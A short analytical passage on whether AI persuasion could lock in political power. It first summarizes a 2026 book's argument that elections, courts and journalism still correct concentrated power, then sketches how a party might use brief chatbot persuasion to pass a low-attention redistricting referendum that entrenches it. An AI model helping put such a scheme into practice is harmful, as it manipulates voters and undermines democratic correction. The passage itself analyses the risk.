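*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that persuasion and surveillance may increase the influence of whoever controls AI, but points out that concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. For a governing party in a democracy, these include the next election, the courts, independent journalists and the freedom to use a different assistant, and a slightly more persuasive chatbot does not disable any of them.

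AI persuasion that wins a party only a short-lived majority might still keep it in power, if the party used that majority to change the electoral rules. For example, a government could hold a referendum on a new way of drawing electoral districts that favours it. The persuasion would only have to last until polling day, and voters seem easier to persuade on ballot measures than in contests between well-known candidates. It would be harder to persuade them to openly abolish a president's term limit, because they would know whom it helped. A technical change might attract so little attention that many voters would first hear the arguments from a chatbot. Even if their opinions drifted back within a year, the new districts would still be in place at the next election.
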